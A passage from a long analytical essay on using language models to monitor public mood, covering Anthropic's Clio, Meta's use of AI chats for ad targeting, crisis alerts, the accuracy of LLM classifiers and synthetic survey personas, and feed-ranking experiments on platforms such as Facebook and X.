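Clio gives the woman considerable protection. No analyst sees her chat, and Clio's definition of private information covers small groups, such as a village of 100 people, as well as individuals. Clio also does not support analysis by place, and it is designed not to produce findings like the line in the mayor's report about growing discontent in the east.

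Some privacy risks remain because Anthropic still holds the original chats, subject to its retention rules, and Clio's privacy steps depend on models following instructions. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to rich written summaries. The best known of these guarantees, differential privacy, puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats, and recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases. In a later audit by Imperial College London, testers could not re-identify any users, though Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

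The larger exposure comes when Anthropic deliberately turns off some of Clio's privacy protections to catch abuse. It drops the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In this mode, Clio monitors individuals. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, grouped them, and reviewed suspicious groups further. It removed some accounts, mostly for campaigning work that its rules forbid. Staff make these decisions, and Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based on a Clio group alone. Still, a setting and an access rule are what separate aggregate from individual monitoring here, and Anthropic controls both.

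In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside teams design studies with it. Anthropic (2026) reports that an Oxford laboratory studied how people feel while using Claude. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These early findings can't settle whether Claude or the user set the tone, since a cheerful user may well draw out a warm reply. The Oxford and Stanford teams each drew on about 250,000 chats, according to the pilot's appendix, and Anthropic staff checked every group of chats before sharing it.

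The researchers saw only categories and percentages. This helps protect privacy but makes accuracy hard to check, because Claude's answers depend on how a researcher words the question and nobody can open the chats to see whether a category fits. The teams could test questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations, but some that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic's contracts let the teams publish findings inconvenient for the company, and Anthropic has released the aggregate data. Unlike Soviet workers, the people who wrote the chats can at least read what researchers concluded from them.

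### Chats as a signal for advertising

Since 16 December 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts, reels and advertisements they see. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI when Meta (2025) announced the change. Meta says a chat about hiking, for example, might lead to hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Storyboard18's *Meta to use AI chats to power ads, starting December 16* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that users could not opt out and that the change did not apply in the UK, the EU or South Korea.

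The company says it does not use conversations about topics such as health, politics, religion, sexual orientation or trade union membership to show people advertisements. The announcement makes no similar promise about which posts people see. The list also omits feelings, so a chat about being lonely on a Friday night might not be covered, though one about depression would presumably count as health.

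Meta's example, hiking, is an interest, and nothing in the announcement shows that Meta sorts people by mood. But people reveal their moods in these chats, and the system that processes the chats also decides what appears next in the feed. Platforms have experimented with changing feeds to see how users' feelings respond. EPIC, an American privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to suspend Meta's use of the chats. One of its complaints was that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but didn't disclose this use until two years later, in a blog post and a brief email. Until then, people confided in the assistant without knowing about the plan.

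### Crisis alerts, flu and consultations

The strongest case for reading an individual's mood is that doing so may prevent a death. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and no transcript.

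This is individual monitoring, and a stranger may read the chat. Unlike with ICE's dossiers, the person has chosen the recipient, gets a warning and can switch the alert off. Anthropic does something narrower. Claude can show the user a banner with helplines from a network that covers more than 170 countries, and the banner, as Anthropic describes it, does not notify a relative.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, disagree about whether ChatGPT's alerts to parents work. Parents of teenagers have been able to receive the alerts since September 2025, and Common Sense Media tested them in October 2026 with more than ten accounts it had created. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered the result, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives both sides. The testers found that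 alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all, and that only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced any. OpenAI replied that a link to a parent's account can take hours to become active, so most of the tests had probably finished before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and that none got a prompt alert. The test used too few accounts to estimate how often the alerts fail, a figure OpenAI could publish.

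Staffing may be part of the problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. The detector's unpublished error rates matter because each false alarm adds to the workload of reviewers like these and can delay help for users who are in danger.

Public-health monitoring needs only group figures. Its best-known test is Google Flu Trends, which began estimating flu levels from people's searches in 2008. In the winter of 2012–13, its peak estimate for the United States was about double the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness that the government's Centers for Disease Control reported, probably because alarming news had led healthy people to search for flu. Researchers could see the mistake because doctors were counting patients separately. OpenAI's estimates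 of psychosis have no separate count to check them against. A health service would need one before planning around the estimates, for instance from a survey of users who agree to a clinical interview.

Summarising a public consultation is the easiest of these uses to defend, since people who respond want the government to read what they wrote. In 2025 the British government tested its tool Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Experts refined the tool's list of themes and reviewed every response by hand. The government reported that the results were nearly identical and that the disagreements barely changed the ranking of the themes. The government was evaluating its own tool, but officials had the original responses and could check any that seemed misclassified.

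## How accurately language models read public opinion

The British officials who tested Consult could check its answers because experts had read every response. An office that monitors 100 million posts can't do that, so it has to rely on tests that researchers have run on much smaller sets of texts. Researchers have tested whether a model labels texts as people would, whether its totals match polls and votes, and whether a synthetic public (a set of language-model personas that stand in for survey respondents) answers as real people do. A good result on one of these tests is little evidence of good results on the others. For example, a program could label every post on X correctly and still mismeasure public opinion in a country where most people never post there.

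### Cheap reading, expensive posts

A language model can classify posts without most of the hand-labelling that older classifiers need. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments*, describe a project in which researchers hand-labelled 6,000 tweets about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, so that a program could classify 1.4 million. With a language model, an analyst can type a question, such as whether worried parents blame the manufacturer or the government. The model can apply that question to posts in many languages and write up the answers as a report.

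Reading posts with a language model is also cheap. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than an English word on average. At 100 tokens per post and 10 cents per million tokens, reading 100 million posts would cost $1,000. Sending a 200-token instruction with each post would triple the bill, and using a model that costs $2 per million tokens would multiply it by another twenty, to $60,000. People who took 10 seconds over each post would need about 278,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 140 full-time staff.

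For anyone outside the platform, buying posts can cost more than having a language model read them. Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, paid X $100 for every 10,000 tweets. At that rate, 100 million tweets would cost $1 million. The platform already has the posts, so it pays only for the model to read them.

### Agreement with human readers

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares 13 language models, the newest of them GPT-5.5, with human readers. The three researchers drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and wrote instructions for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text was negative campaigning. They labelled the texts themselves, without discussing them, and gave the models the same instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree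 no more often than they would by chance.

On the seven tasks where the human readers agreed best, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, agreement among the humans fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models and the humans mostly had trouble with the same texts. This is good evidence that a recent model can replace a careful but untrained reader, but weaker evidence that it can replace trained coding teams, who practise together and settle their differences before they start.

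The worst task was "emotive rhetoric". The three readers agreed on only 53% of their yes-or-no decisions, and their alpha was slightly below zero. If people can't agree on whether a speech is emotive, there is no right answer for a model to match, and a dashboard that reports emotion to the nearest percentage point implies more precision than human readers have.

Clearer instructions can help. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one set of instructions with firmer definitions and rules for mixed cases, human agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well. For texts that stay ambiguous, they propose reporting a range. If 8 posts in 100 are clearly negative and another 10 could reasonably go either way, the report would give "between 8% and 18%". The range shows officials how much of a later change might be a matter of interpretation.

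*Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) shows that a model can score fairly well against unreliable labels. The model sorted tweets about the vote as "pro", "anti" or "neutral" and reached an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the relevant texts it found, and its maximum is 1. The answer key came from two people who first labelled the tweets separately. They agreed on 84.6% of their decisions, but their average kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was only 0.32. Such a gap usually arises when one answer is much more common than the rest, so that two people can agree often while disagreeing about the less common answers.

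Models can also fail where people have no trouble. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested seven models on descriptions of rituals. Human coders agreed almost perfectly on whether people sang in synchrony (kappa 0.92), but the models' average F1 on that question was 0.57. Across six features, agreement was 0.23 among the models and 0.57 among the humans. Ambiguity can't explain the singing result. The models may have been bad at applying an unfamiliar category, and monitoring offices often invent categories, such as ICE's undefined "negative references" and the "social developments" on the Baidu-linked server. A good score on ordinary sentiment is weak evidence that a model will handle such categories well.

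### Health, sarcasm and smaller languages

Errors in classifying health posts can lean in one direction. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 on 1,600 Facebook and Twitter messages about the HPV vaccine and heated tobacco, each judged by three experts. On messages with a clear view, accuracy ranged from about 68% to 98%. But GPT-4 Turbo recognised 93% of anti-vaccine messages on Facebook and only 84% of pro-vaccine ones. On Twitter, it recognised 83% of anti-vaccine messages and 90% of pro-vaccine ones.

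The model labeled most of the missed messages neutral. If each platform had 500 opponents and 500 supporters of the vaccine, the model would count about 464 opponents and 418 supporters on Facebook, and about 412 opponents and 452 supporters on Twitter. A health department would conclude that opposition was stronger on Facebook, though opinion on the two platforms was identical. These models date from 2024 and newer ones are very likely better, but a department would have to test its own model on each platform to know whether the bias remained.

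Neutral messages were harder still, with accuracy between 31% and 79%. Llama 3, the best of the three on clear views, recognised only 31% of the neutral Facebook posts about the vaccine. Neutral posts are often the largest group. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) used a language model to sort about 800 Reddit posts on data centres and put 57% of them in the "no stance" group. A model that recognised only 31% of those would have wrongly assigned an opinion to about 39 of every 100 posts in the set.

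Sarcasm is a known difficulty for language models, and its effect on their accuracy is hard to measure. "Day four without water. Great job, everyone" is a complaint with no negative word. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues, 2026) lists sarcasm, negation and emojis among the cues that can change a text's emotional meaning, but its scores don't separate them. An average error rate may also hide the worst errors. If people grow more sarcastic as they grow angrier, a model will miss the anger in more of their posts when a mayor most needs to know about it.

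Poor performance in languages with little text online is a larger and better-measured weakness. *BRIGHTER* (2025) contains texts in 28 languages, with emotions labeled by fluent speakers. It scores models on macro-F1, an average out of 100 that weights rare and common emotions equally. The best language model reached about 80 in Hindi and 66 in English, but 27 in Yoruba, 22 in Zulu and 20 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. Rewording the question in English moved one model's score between 62 and 66, enough to create a false trend if someone edits the prompt during monitoring. State bodies may not use the collection for high-risk purposes without its creators' approval.

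Shernazarov and colleagues tested two small models that anyone can download on nine of these languages. Without extra training, the systems scored between 41 and 47. Training on about 11,000 labelled texts raised the best ones to 53. For these languages, an analyst who wants better results may have to go back to collecting labelled examples, an expense that language models were supposed to remove.

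Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel (2025), in *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, report much better results from South Africa. To help government departments find out what was troubling people, they collected over 16,000 tweets on ten subjects such as sanitation and policing. GPT-4 mislabelled the sentiment of 8.6% of the English tweets, 7.0% of those in Sepedi and 7.3% of those in Setswana, so it did no worse in the smaller languages. When five models voted, the error rate fell to 0.5%.

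The first finding is plausible, since three-way sentiment is an easier task than picking out emotions. The second needs caution. If five models each err on about a tenth of posts, and their mistakes are unrelated, three or more will err together on about 1 post in 100. An error rate of 0.5% would require even less overlap, but Nakamura and colleagues found that models tend to make mistakes on the same texts. The human labellers in the South African study also disagreed on only 0.6% of a sample of 1,000 tweets, so these tweets were probably much clearer than most of what a ministry would collect. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages, and every model did better in English.

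For Uyghur and Tibetan, the languages in which China is developing monitoring tools, the best evidence is about models' general language ability. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) found that most models could not even identify a text as Uyghur, and that Chinese models did no better than Western ones. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on basic tasks including text classification, reading comprehension, translation and arithmetic. Gemini 3 Flash came top with 71 out of 100 in Tibetan, 65 in Mongolian and 68 in Uyghur, compared with averages of 44, 32 and 47.

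DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48 in Uyghur, and Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that appeared most often in the code OpenAI saw for the "Qianyue" monitoring tool, scored 33. These scores suggest that an ordinary downloaded model used to judge Uyghur posts in 2025 could often barely read them. The scores can't be converted into an error rate for sentiment, and a model that the state built for this purpose might do better.

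### How a fairly good classifier can invent anger

Even a classifier that does well on such tests can produce misleading totals. Its sensitivity is the share of truly negative posts that it flags as negative, and its specificity is the share of all other posts that it correctly leaves unflagged. In a town where 10% of posts are truly negative, a classifier with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% would flag about 17.5% of posts as negative.

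Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts are negative, and a classifier correctly flags 85 of them. It also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. It therefore labels 175 posts, or 17.5%, as negative, when only 10% are. The errors do not cancel out because there are nine times as many non-negative posts as negative ones, so the classifier wrongly flags 90 posts but misses only 15.

Anyone who knows the two rates can undo this. The reported share equals sensitivity times the true share, plus the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) times the rest. Rearranging gives:

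true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.175 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The formula corrects the total but not the individual labels. Only 85 of the 175 flagged posts, or 49%, are truly negative. An office can accept these errors if it only wants to know how the town feels overall. But if it keeps a list of the people who wrote the flagged posts, more than half the entries are wrong, and correcting the total doesn't show which ones.

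The formula is also accurate only if the two rates stay constant. If a new joke spreads or the company updates the model, specificity could slip from 90% to 85% without anyone noticing. The estimate of anger would then rise even though nobody in town is angrier.

| Per 1,000 posts, of which 100 are truly negative | Specificity 90% | Specificity slips to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts flagged | 85 | 85 |
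| Other posts flagged by mistake | 90 | 135 |
| Reported share | 17.5% | 22% |
| Share after correction with the old rates | 10% | 16% |
| Flagged posts that are truly negative | 49% | 39% |

The corrected figure has risen by six points, and the mayor hears that anger has grown by more than half. The correction makes this worse in one way, because a corrected figure looks trustworthy.

The only protection is to have people keep labeling fresh random samples, which takes more work than it sounds. If staff label 1,000 random posts, about 900 will not be negative, which is enough to estimate specificity only to within about two points either way. Even if sensitivity were known exactly, the corrected share of negative posts could then be anywhere from about 7.5% to 12.3%. But staff can estimate that share directly from the same 1,000 labels, at 10% plus or minus about two points. To learn the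 town's overall mood on one day, the council could skip the classifier and have a few people read posts for an afternoon. Running a model over every post is useful when the council wants figures for each district and hour, or wants to find particular people.

### Totals against votes and polls

Elections are the best outside check on estimates of public opinion because their results are public. Early attempts to forecast them by counting tweets did badly, partly because the number of tweets doesn't match the number of voters. Newer methods start with individual users. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one that inferred users' stances from whom they retweeted, then weighted them by city or past election results. The weighted estimates were more accurate than traditional polls.

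Before the 2024 American election, Cerina used a language model to estimate how people would vote from their activity on X. Over ten days in October, the system picked about 1,050 users, some of whom had posted about the candidates and others only about trending topics. GPT-4o read each person's profile and recent posts and guessed their sex, age, ethnicity, income, past vote and current choice. A statistical model then estimated how each type of person would vote and weighted the types by their numbers in each state, using census and past-vote data.

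The forecast called 50 of 51 contests correctly and missed Nevada. But only six states changed hands in 2024, so repeating the 2020 winners would have got 45 right. Predicting the margins is a harder test. The typical error was 7.3 points across all the contests and about 3 points in the seven swing states, which was roughly as good as the average pollster. The forecast's 90% ranges were too narrow, and contained only 61% of the real margins.

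The method's two largest misses were among people aged 18 to 25 and Hispanic voters. Pollsters use different age groups, which explains part of the gap for young people. Other polls showed Hispanic voters moving about 19 points towards the Republicans, but the method found a move of 1 point. Cerina suspects the model relied on stereotypes and misclassified some Hispanic Republicans as white. If so, weighting by group can't fix the error, because it depends on having put people in the right groups.

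The weakest result for monitoring concerns change over time, which is what a mood dashboard is meant to show. Cerina's test of whether the estimates rose and fell with the polls was inconclusive, with only five rounds of about 1,000 people each. Cerina could not extend the test with newer versions of the model because they declined the task too often, and had to keep using the old one. Although the method published only group figures, a model first had to guess the ethnicity, income and vote of a thousand account holders who had not been asked.

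A cheaper method is to ask a model what the public thinks. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used a record of several models' daily predictions of how voters would rate the candidates in the 2024 US presidential campaign, and compared them with five polls. All nine configurations that gave usable figures for Kamala Harris overestimated her rating. The median prediction was that about 60% of voters saw her favourably, which was 10 to 15 points too high, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put the figure above 80%. For Donald Trump the errors were smaller and went both ways. Web access did not reliably improve accuracy. One model refused to predict Harris's rating but predicted Trump's, so refusals could also bias a comparison between candidates.

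### Synthetic publics

To poll a synthetic public, a researcher tells a language model to answer as, for instance, a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio, asks it a survey question, and repeats this for hundreds of invented people. The method is attractive because nobody refuses to answer and it costs little. In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) polled 4,000 personas about a proposed data centre for $36.20.

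Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max the same 1,000 resident profiles for Taylor County, Texas, so the differences in the answers came from the models. Of the Qwen personas, 91% expected good economic effects, while 80% of the GPT-5 personas expected mixed ones. Two in five GPT-5 personas distrusted the government to regulate the project, but almost no Qwen personas did. The researchers had planned to calibrate the answers against a small survey of real people but lacked the money, so they could report only that the personas raised the same topics as respondents to a national poll.

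Nearly 44% of the GPT-5 personas in Taylor County favoured the data centre project and 54% were neutral, which leaves about 2% against. By contrast, in *The Infrastructure Divide*, 31% of Reddit posts opposed data centres and 12% favoured them. Reddit users are not a sample of Taylor County, so this doesn't prove the personas wrong, but a developer who had seen only the personas could be unprepared for opposition at the public hearing.

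In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of predicting opinion with GPT-4o mini against a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They used 84 policy questions and 20 groups defined by ideology, race and gender. In one method, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of the group. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The direct estimate was closer to the survey results in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. When the model answered as individuals, the answers were far too similar to one another. The survey came out before the model's training data ended, so the training data may have included summaries of the results, which would make both methods look more accurate than they are.

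Simulated respondents can match a survey's overall percentages and still be implausible as individuals. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared personas from Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol with real respondents to three American surveys. Knowing what someone thinks about climate policy usually does little to predict their view of veterans' health care. But opinions on unrelated subjects were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the personas as among real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the most extreme, though they tested it on only one of the surveys.

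Common remedies, such as telling the model to avoid stereotypes, mostly made the personas answer more randomly. With these remedies, Qwen personas asked the same question twice were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people asked ten days apart. Bang and colleagues did better by giving each persona a few fixed departures from its party's line, but the personas' answers still differed from real respondents' by more than two human samples differ from each other. A ministry that tested a message on ordinary personas would probably underestimate how many people were open to persuasion, because those personas are loyal partisans.

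### When the output is a report

Officials are more likely to read a paragraph than a table, but a written report is harder to check than a label. *OPOR-Bench* (2025) tests how well models write reports on online public opinion. A language model evaluator scores each report from 1 to 5 on 15 criteria, which include factual accuracy against reference material, coverage of the range of opinion, and the quality of the recommendations. Because recommendations are scored, the model's job includes advising officials on how to respond to the mood it describes.

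Using one model to grade another is cheap, but the grades may not reflect how well people feel represented. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a study in which people wrote down their opinions on a question, then judged summaries of everyone's opinions, partly on how well each summary represented their own. When models judged the same summaries under the same guidelines, their ratings for representativeness and policy approval had a correlation of only about 0.30 to 0.35 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect. A report can therefore score well with a model and still omit the point someone cared about most, so checking whether it represents people requires asking them.

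### What no correction repairs

The discussion so far covers only posts that people wrote. The correction formula only adjusts the labels on those posts.

Most people post nothing. According to Cerina, about 22% of Americans use X, and well-educated and well-off people are heavily overrepresented among them. Other platforms skew differently. *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of Bluesky users labelled by their stance on the 2024 candidates, reflects that platform's left-leaning membership. Weighting helps when people who don't post hold similar views to those who do and who share their age, income and past vote. It fails when posting is related to opinion even within these groups, as it would be if the residents most worn down by a water shortage had no time to write about it.

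A few of the people who do post have a large influence on measured opinion, which can also change with what the analyst counts. The Reddit posts against data centres outnumbered the favourable ones by about 2.5 to 1, but drew 8.5 times as many comments. Even if every post were labelled correctly, an analyst who counted posts would report a moderate tilt against data centres, while one who counted comments would report a much stronger one.

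Cerina's system asked the model whether each account belonged to a real person and dropped the rest. This catches newspapers and clumsy bots, but it is much less likely to catch a fake account designed to look like a nurse from Leeds. Detecting those accounts is a separate problem. If one gets through, a classifier will correctly mark its complaint as negative, and the system will count it as local opinion.

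Fear can remove real complaints from the data. In 1935 the Hannover police admitted that people were hiding their opinions too well for reports on the public mood to be reliable. A sentiment dashboard doesn't show how much people are hiding. If a police officer visits a woman after she posts a complaint about the council, she may write nothing next time, or write that the council is doing its best. The classifier will label that second post as positive, and a human reader would agree. Negative posts might fall from 10% to 6% with the model's sensitivity and specificity unchanged, and a fresh sample of hand-labelled posts would confirm the lower figure. To find the missing four points, someone would have to survey people in a way they trusted to be anonymous.

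## What feed experiments show about changing mood

A platform can change how its users feel without writing, faking or deleting any posts, by choosing which of other people's posts they read first. Suppose 400 people in the town with the broken water main have posted about it today, and 80 of the posts are cheerful or neutral. If the platform ranks those 80 at the top, most residents will never reach the complaints. Some may feel calmer because they have read calm posts. Others may conclude that their neighbours have stopped worrying and not post their own complaints, so the council's dashboard shows less anger the next day. A few may start following the cheerful accounts and will keep seeing their posts after the platform restores the old order.

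Researchers test such effects by randomly assigning users to different feeds, so any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the feed. They usually report the difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A person who starts in the middle and improves by 0.06 SD overtakes about 2 people in every 100.

### One week on Facebook in 2012

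For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the news feeds of randomly chosen users without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 people. Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two at Cornell University. A program counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list. By that test, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% negative. In one experiment, each time a user loaded the feed, the system left out each positive post with a probability of 10% to 90%, depending on the user. The other experiment did the same with negative posts. Each experiment had a control group that lost a similar proportion of posts picked at random.

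The experiment measured the share of positive and negative words in users' own posts. For every 10,000 words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about 10 fewer positive words and four more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones. The largest of these effects were 0.02 standard deviations. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week. At that rate, an average user who saw fewer positive posts would have written one fewer positive word every five weeks. Users in that group also wrote 3.3% fewer words in total.

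Panger, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the design was poor because hiding one kind of post raises the proportion of the others. If the system drops half of the positive posts, negative ones rise from 22.4% of the feed to about 29%. People may therefore have written more negatively because they saw less good news or because bad news took up more of the feed. Kramer and colleagues had argued that copying could not explain why people wrote more positive words when the system hid negative posts. Panger argues that it could, because positive posts had probably become a larger share of what those people read.

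The way feeling is measured is a bigger problem. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, asked young adults in four studies how they felt at various times of day, and compared the answers with the emotion words in the same people's Facebook posts. The word counts and the reported feelings did not predict each other. Simulations with very large numbers of observations did show a relationship, but in three of the six models it ran in the wrong direction. When human judges rated the posts, their ratings consistently predicted how the writers felt.

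The 2012 experiment is therefore decent evidence that a feed affects what people write, but poor evidence that it affects what they feel. Even so, this matters for monitoring, because re-ranking a feed, like deleting posts, could lower the anger shown on a dashboard without making anyone less angry. A language model that reads posts roughly as a human judge does would probably measure feeling better than a word list does.

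### Whether accepting the terms is consent

The paper said that users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell's ethics board decided that its own rules did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, published in July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish the paper. Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal policy on research with human subjects, but expressed concern that its practices might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

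*All the world's a laboratory*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes intense debate over whether accepting terms of service can count as consent to a manipulated feed. According to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, an analysis of the debate, defenders weighed the benefits of such studies against the harms, while critics questioned whether scientists had the right to make people research subjects at all. Pew Research Center thought the debate had drawn attention away from the result, which it summed up as "not much, actually".

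The effect was small, which is a reasonable response to concerns about harm but not to objections about the unequal roles, and Facebook could not have known the size before it ran the test. Academic teams have since tended to ask for consent and pay participants. This settles much of the ethical problem but limits their samples to people willing to join an experiment.

### Turning the ranking off, or the whole platform

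Around the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics work with its staff to design experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the usual ranking with a newest-first feed for consenting users over three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends.

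Switching to a chronological feed did not significantly change users' political attitudes or their affective polarization, which is how much more they dislike the other party's supporters than their own. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. Companion experiments that cut reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also left attitudes unchanged, as Andrew Guess discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. The chronological feed contained less incivility but more politics, and the effects of these two changes may have cancelled out. None of these results concerns mood directly.

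The same project did measure mood in an experiment in which people left the platforms altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about quitting, and the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, everyone reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

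People who left Facebook scored 0.060 SD better on an index of the three answers, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. The Instagram result was not significant by the researchers' own threshold after they adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, improves well-being by 0.27 SD.

On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 gained most, improving by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group. On Facebook, people over 35 gained most. These subgroup comparisons were not in the original plan, so they are less reliable than the averages. Participants whose phones had tracking software spent three-quarters of the time they saved on Facebook, and all the time they saved on Instagram, on other apps. The experiment therefore measures the effect of switching apps more than the effect of giving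 up a phone.

### Sorting hostile posts with a language model

Language models can make changes to a feed more targeted by screening posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), tested this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted X's "For You" feed. One program picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 checked each one for eight features, such as dislike of the other party's supporters or approval of political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

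After three days of ordinary feeds, the extension changed the treated participants' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts down the feed, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529, it inserted extra hostile posts from the participant's own side, raising exposure by 23%. Participants occasionally rated a feeling from 0 to 100 in a survey post within the feed. Reducing hostile posts lowered anger by 5.05 points and sadness by 3.68, while adding them raised anger by 5.13 and sadness by 4.38. Calm and excitement did not change in either experiment.

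The day after the experiment, participants said how often they had felt each emotion over the previous week, and the differences were no longer significant. The yellow posts sat right next to where a hostile post was or would have been, so they recorded reactions within moments. The change in feelings towards the other party lasted longer. On the final survey's 100-degree scale of warmth, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder.

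Two findings matter for covert steering. First, about 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the researchers found no significant change in how often people visited, liked or reposted. Second, the median participant in the second experiment saw only about five extra hostile posts a day, while the median participant in the first had 22 pushed down, yet anger changed by the same amount. A few well-placed posts may be enough to worsen someone's mood briefly, although the extension chose the added posts from the most hostile it could find.

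Piccardi and colleagues ran their test for a week on one platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five re-rankings for six months on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people. One promoted compassionate or curious posts and demoted insults. Another inserted news from 95 credible outlets, and a third used GPT-4o to find posts that broke political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position. Taken together, the five reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. Because the study tested ten outcomes, one result that just passes the usual significance threshold could be due to chance, but all five re-rankings moved polarization in the same direction.

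The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, but they made people's reported experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The added news was one of the two main causes, though it was also among the most effective changes at reducing polarization. A platform that used a ranking to improve one feeling could worsen another that it was not measuring. Time spent fell by about 0.4 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.3 minutes on X, so gentler ranking does not necessarily shrink a company's audience.

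### X's own algorithm

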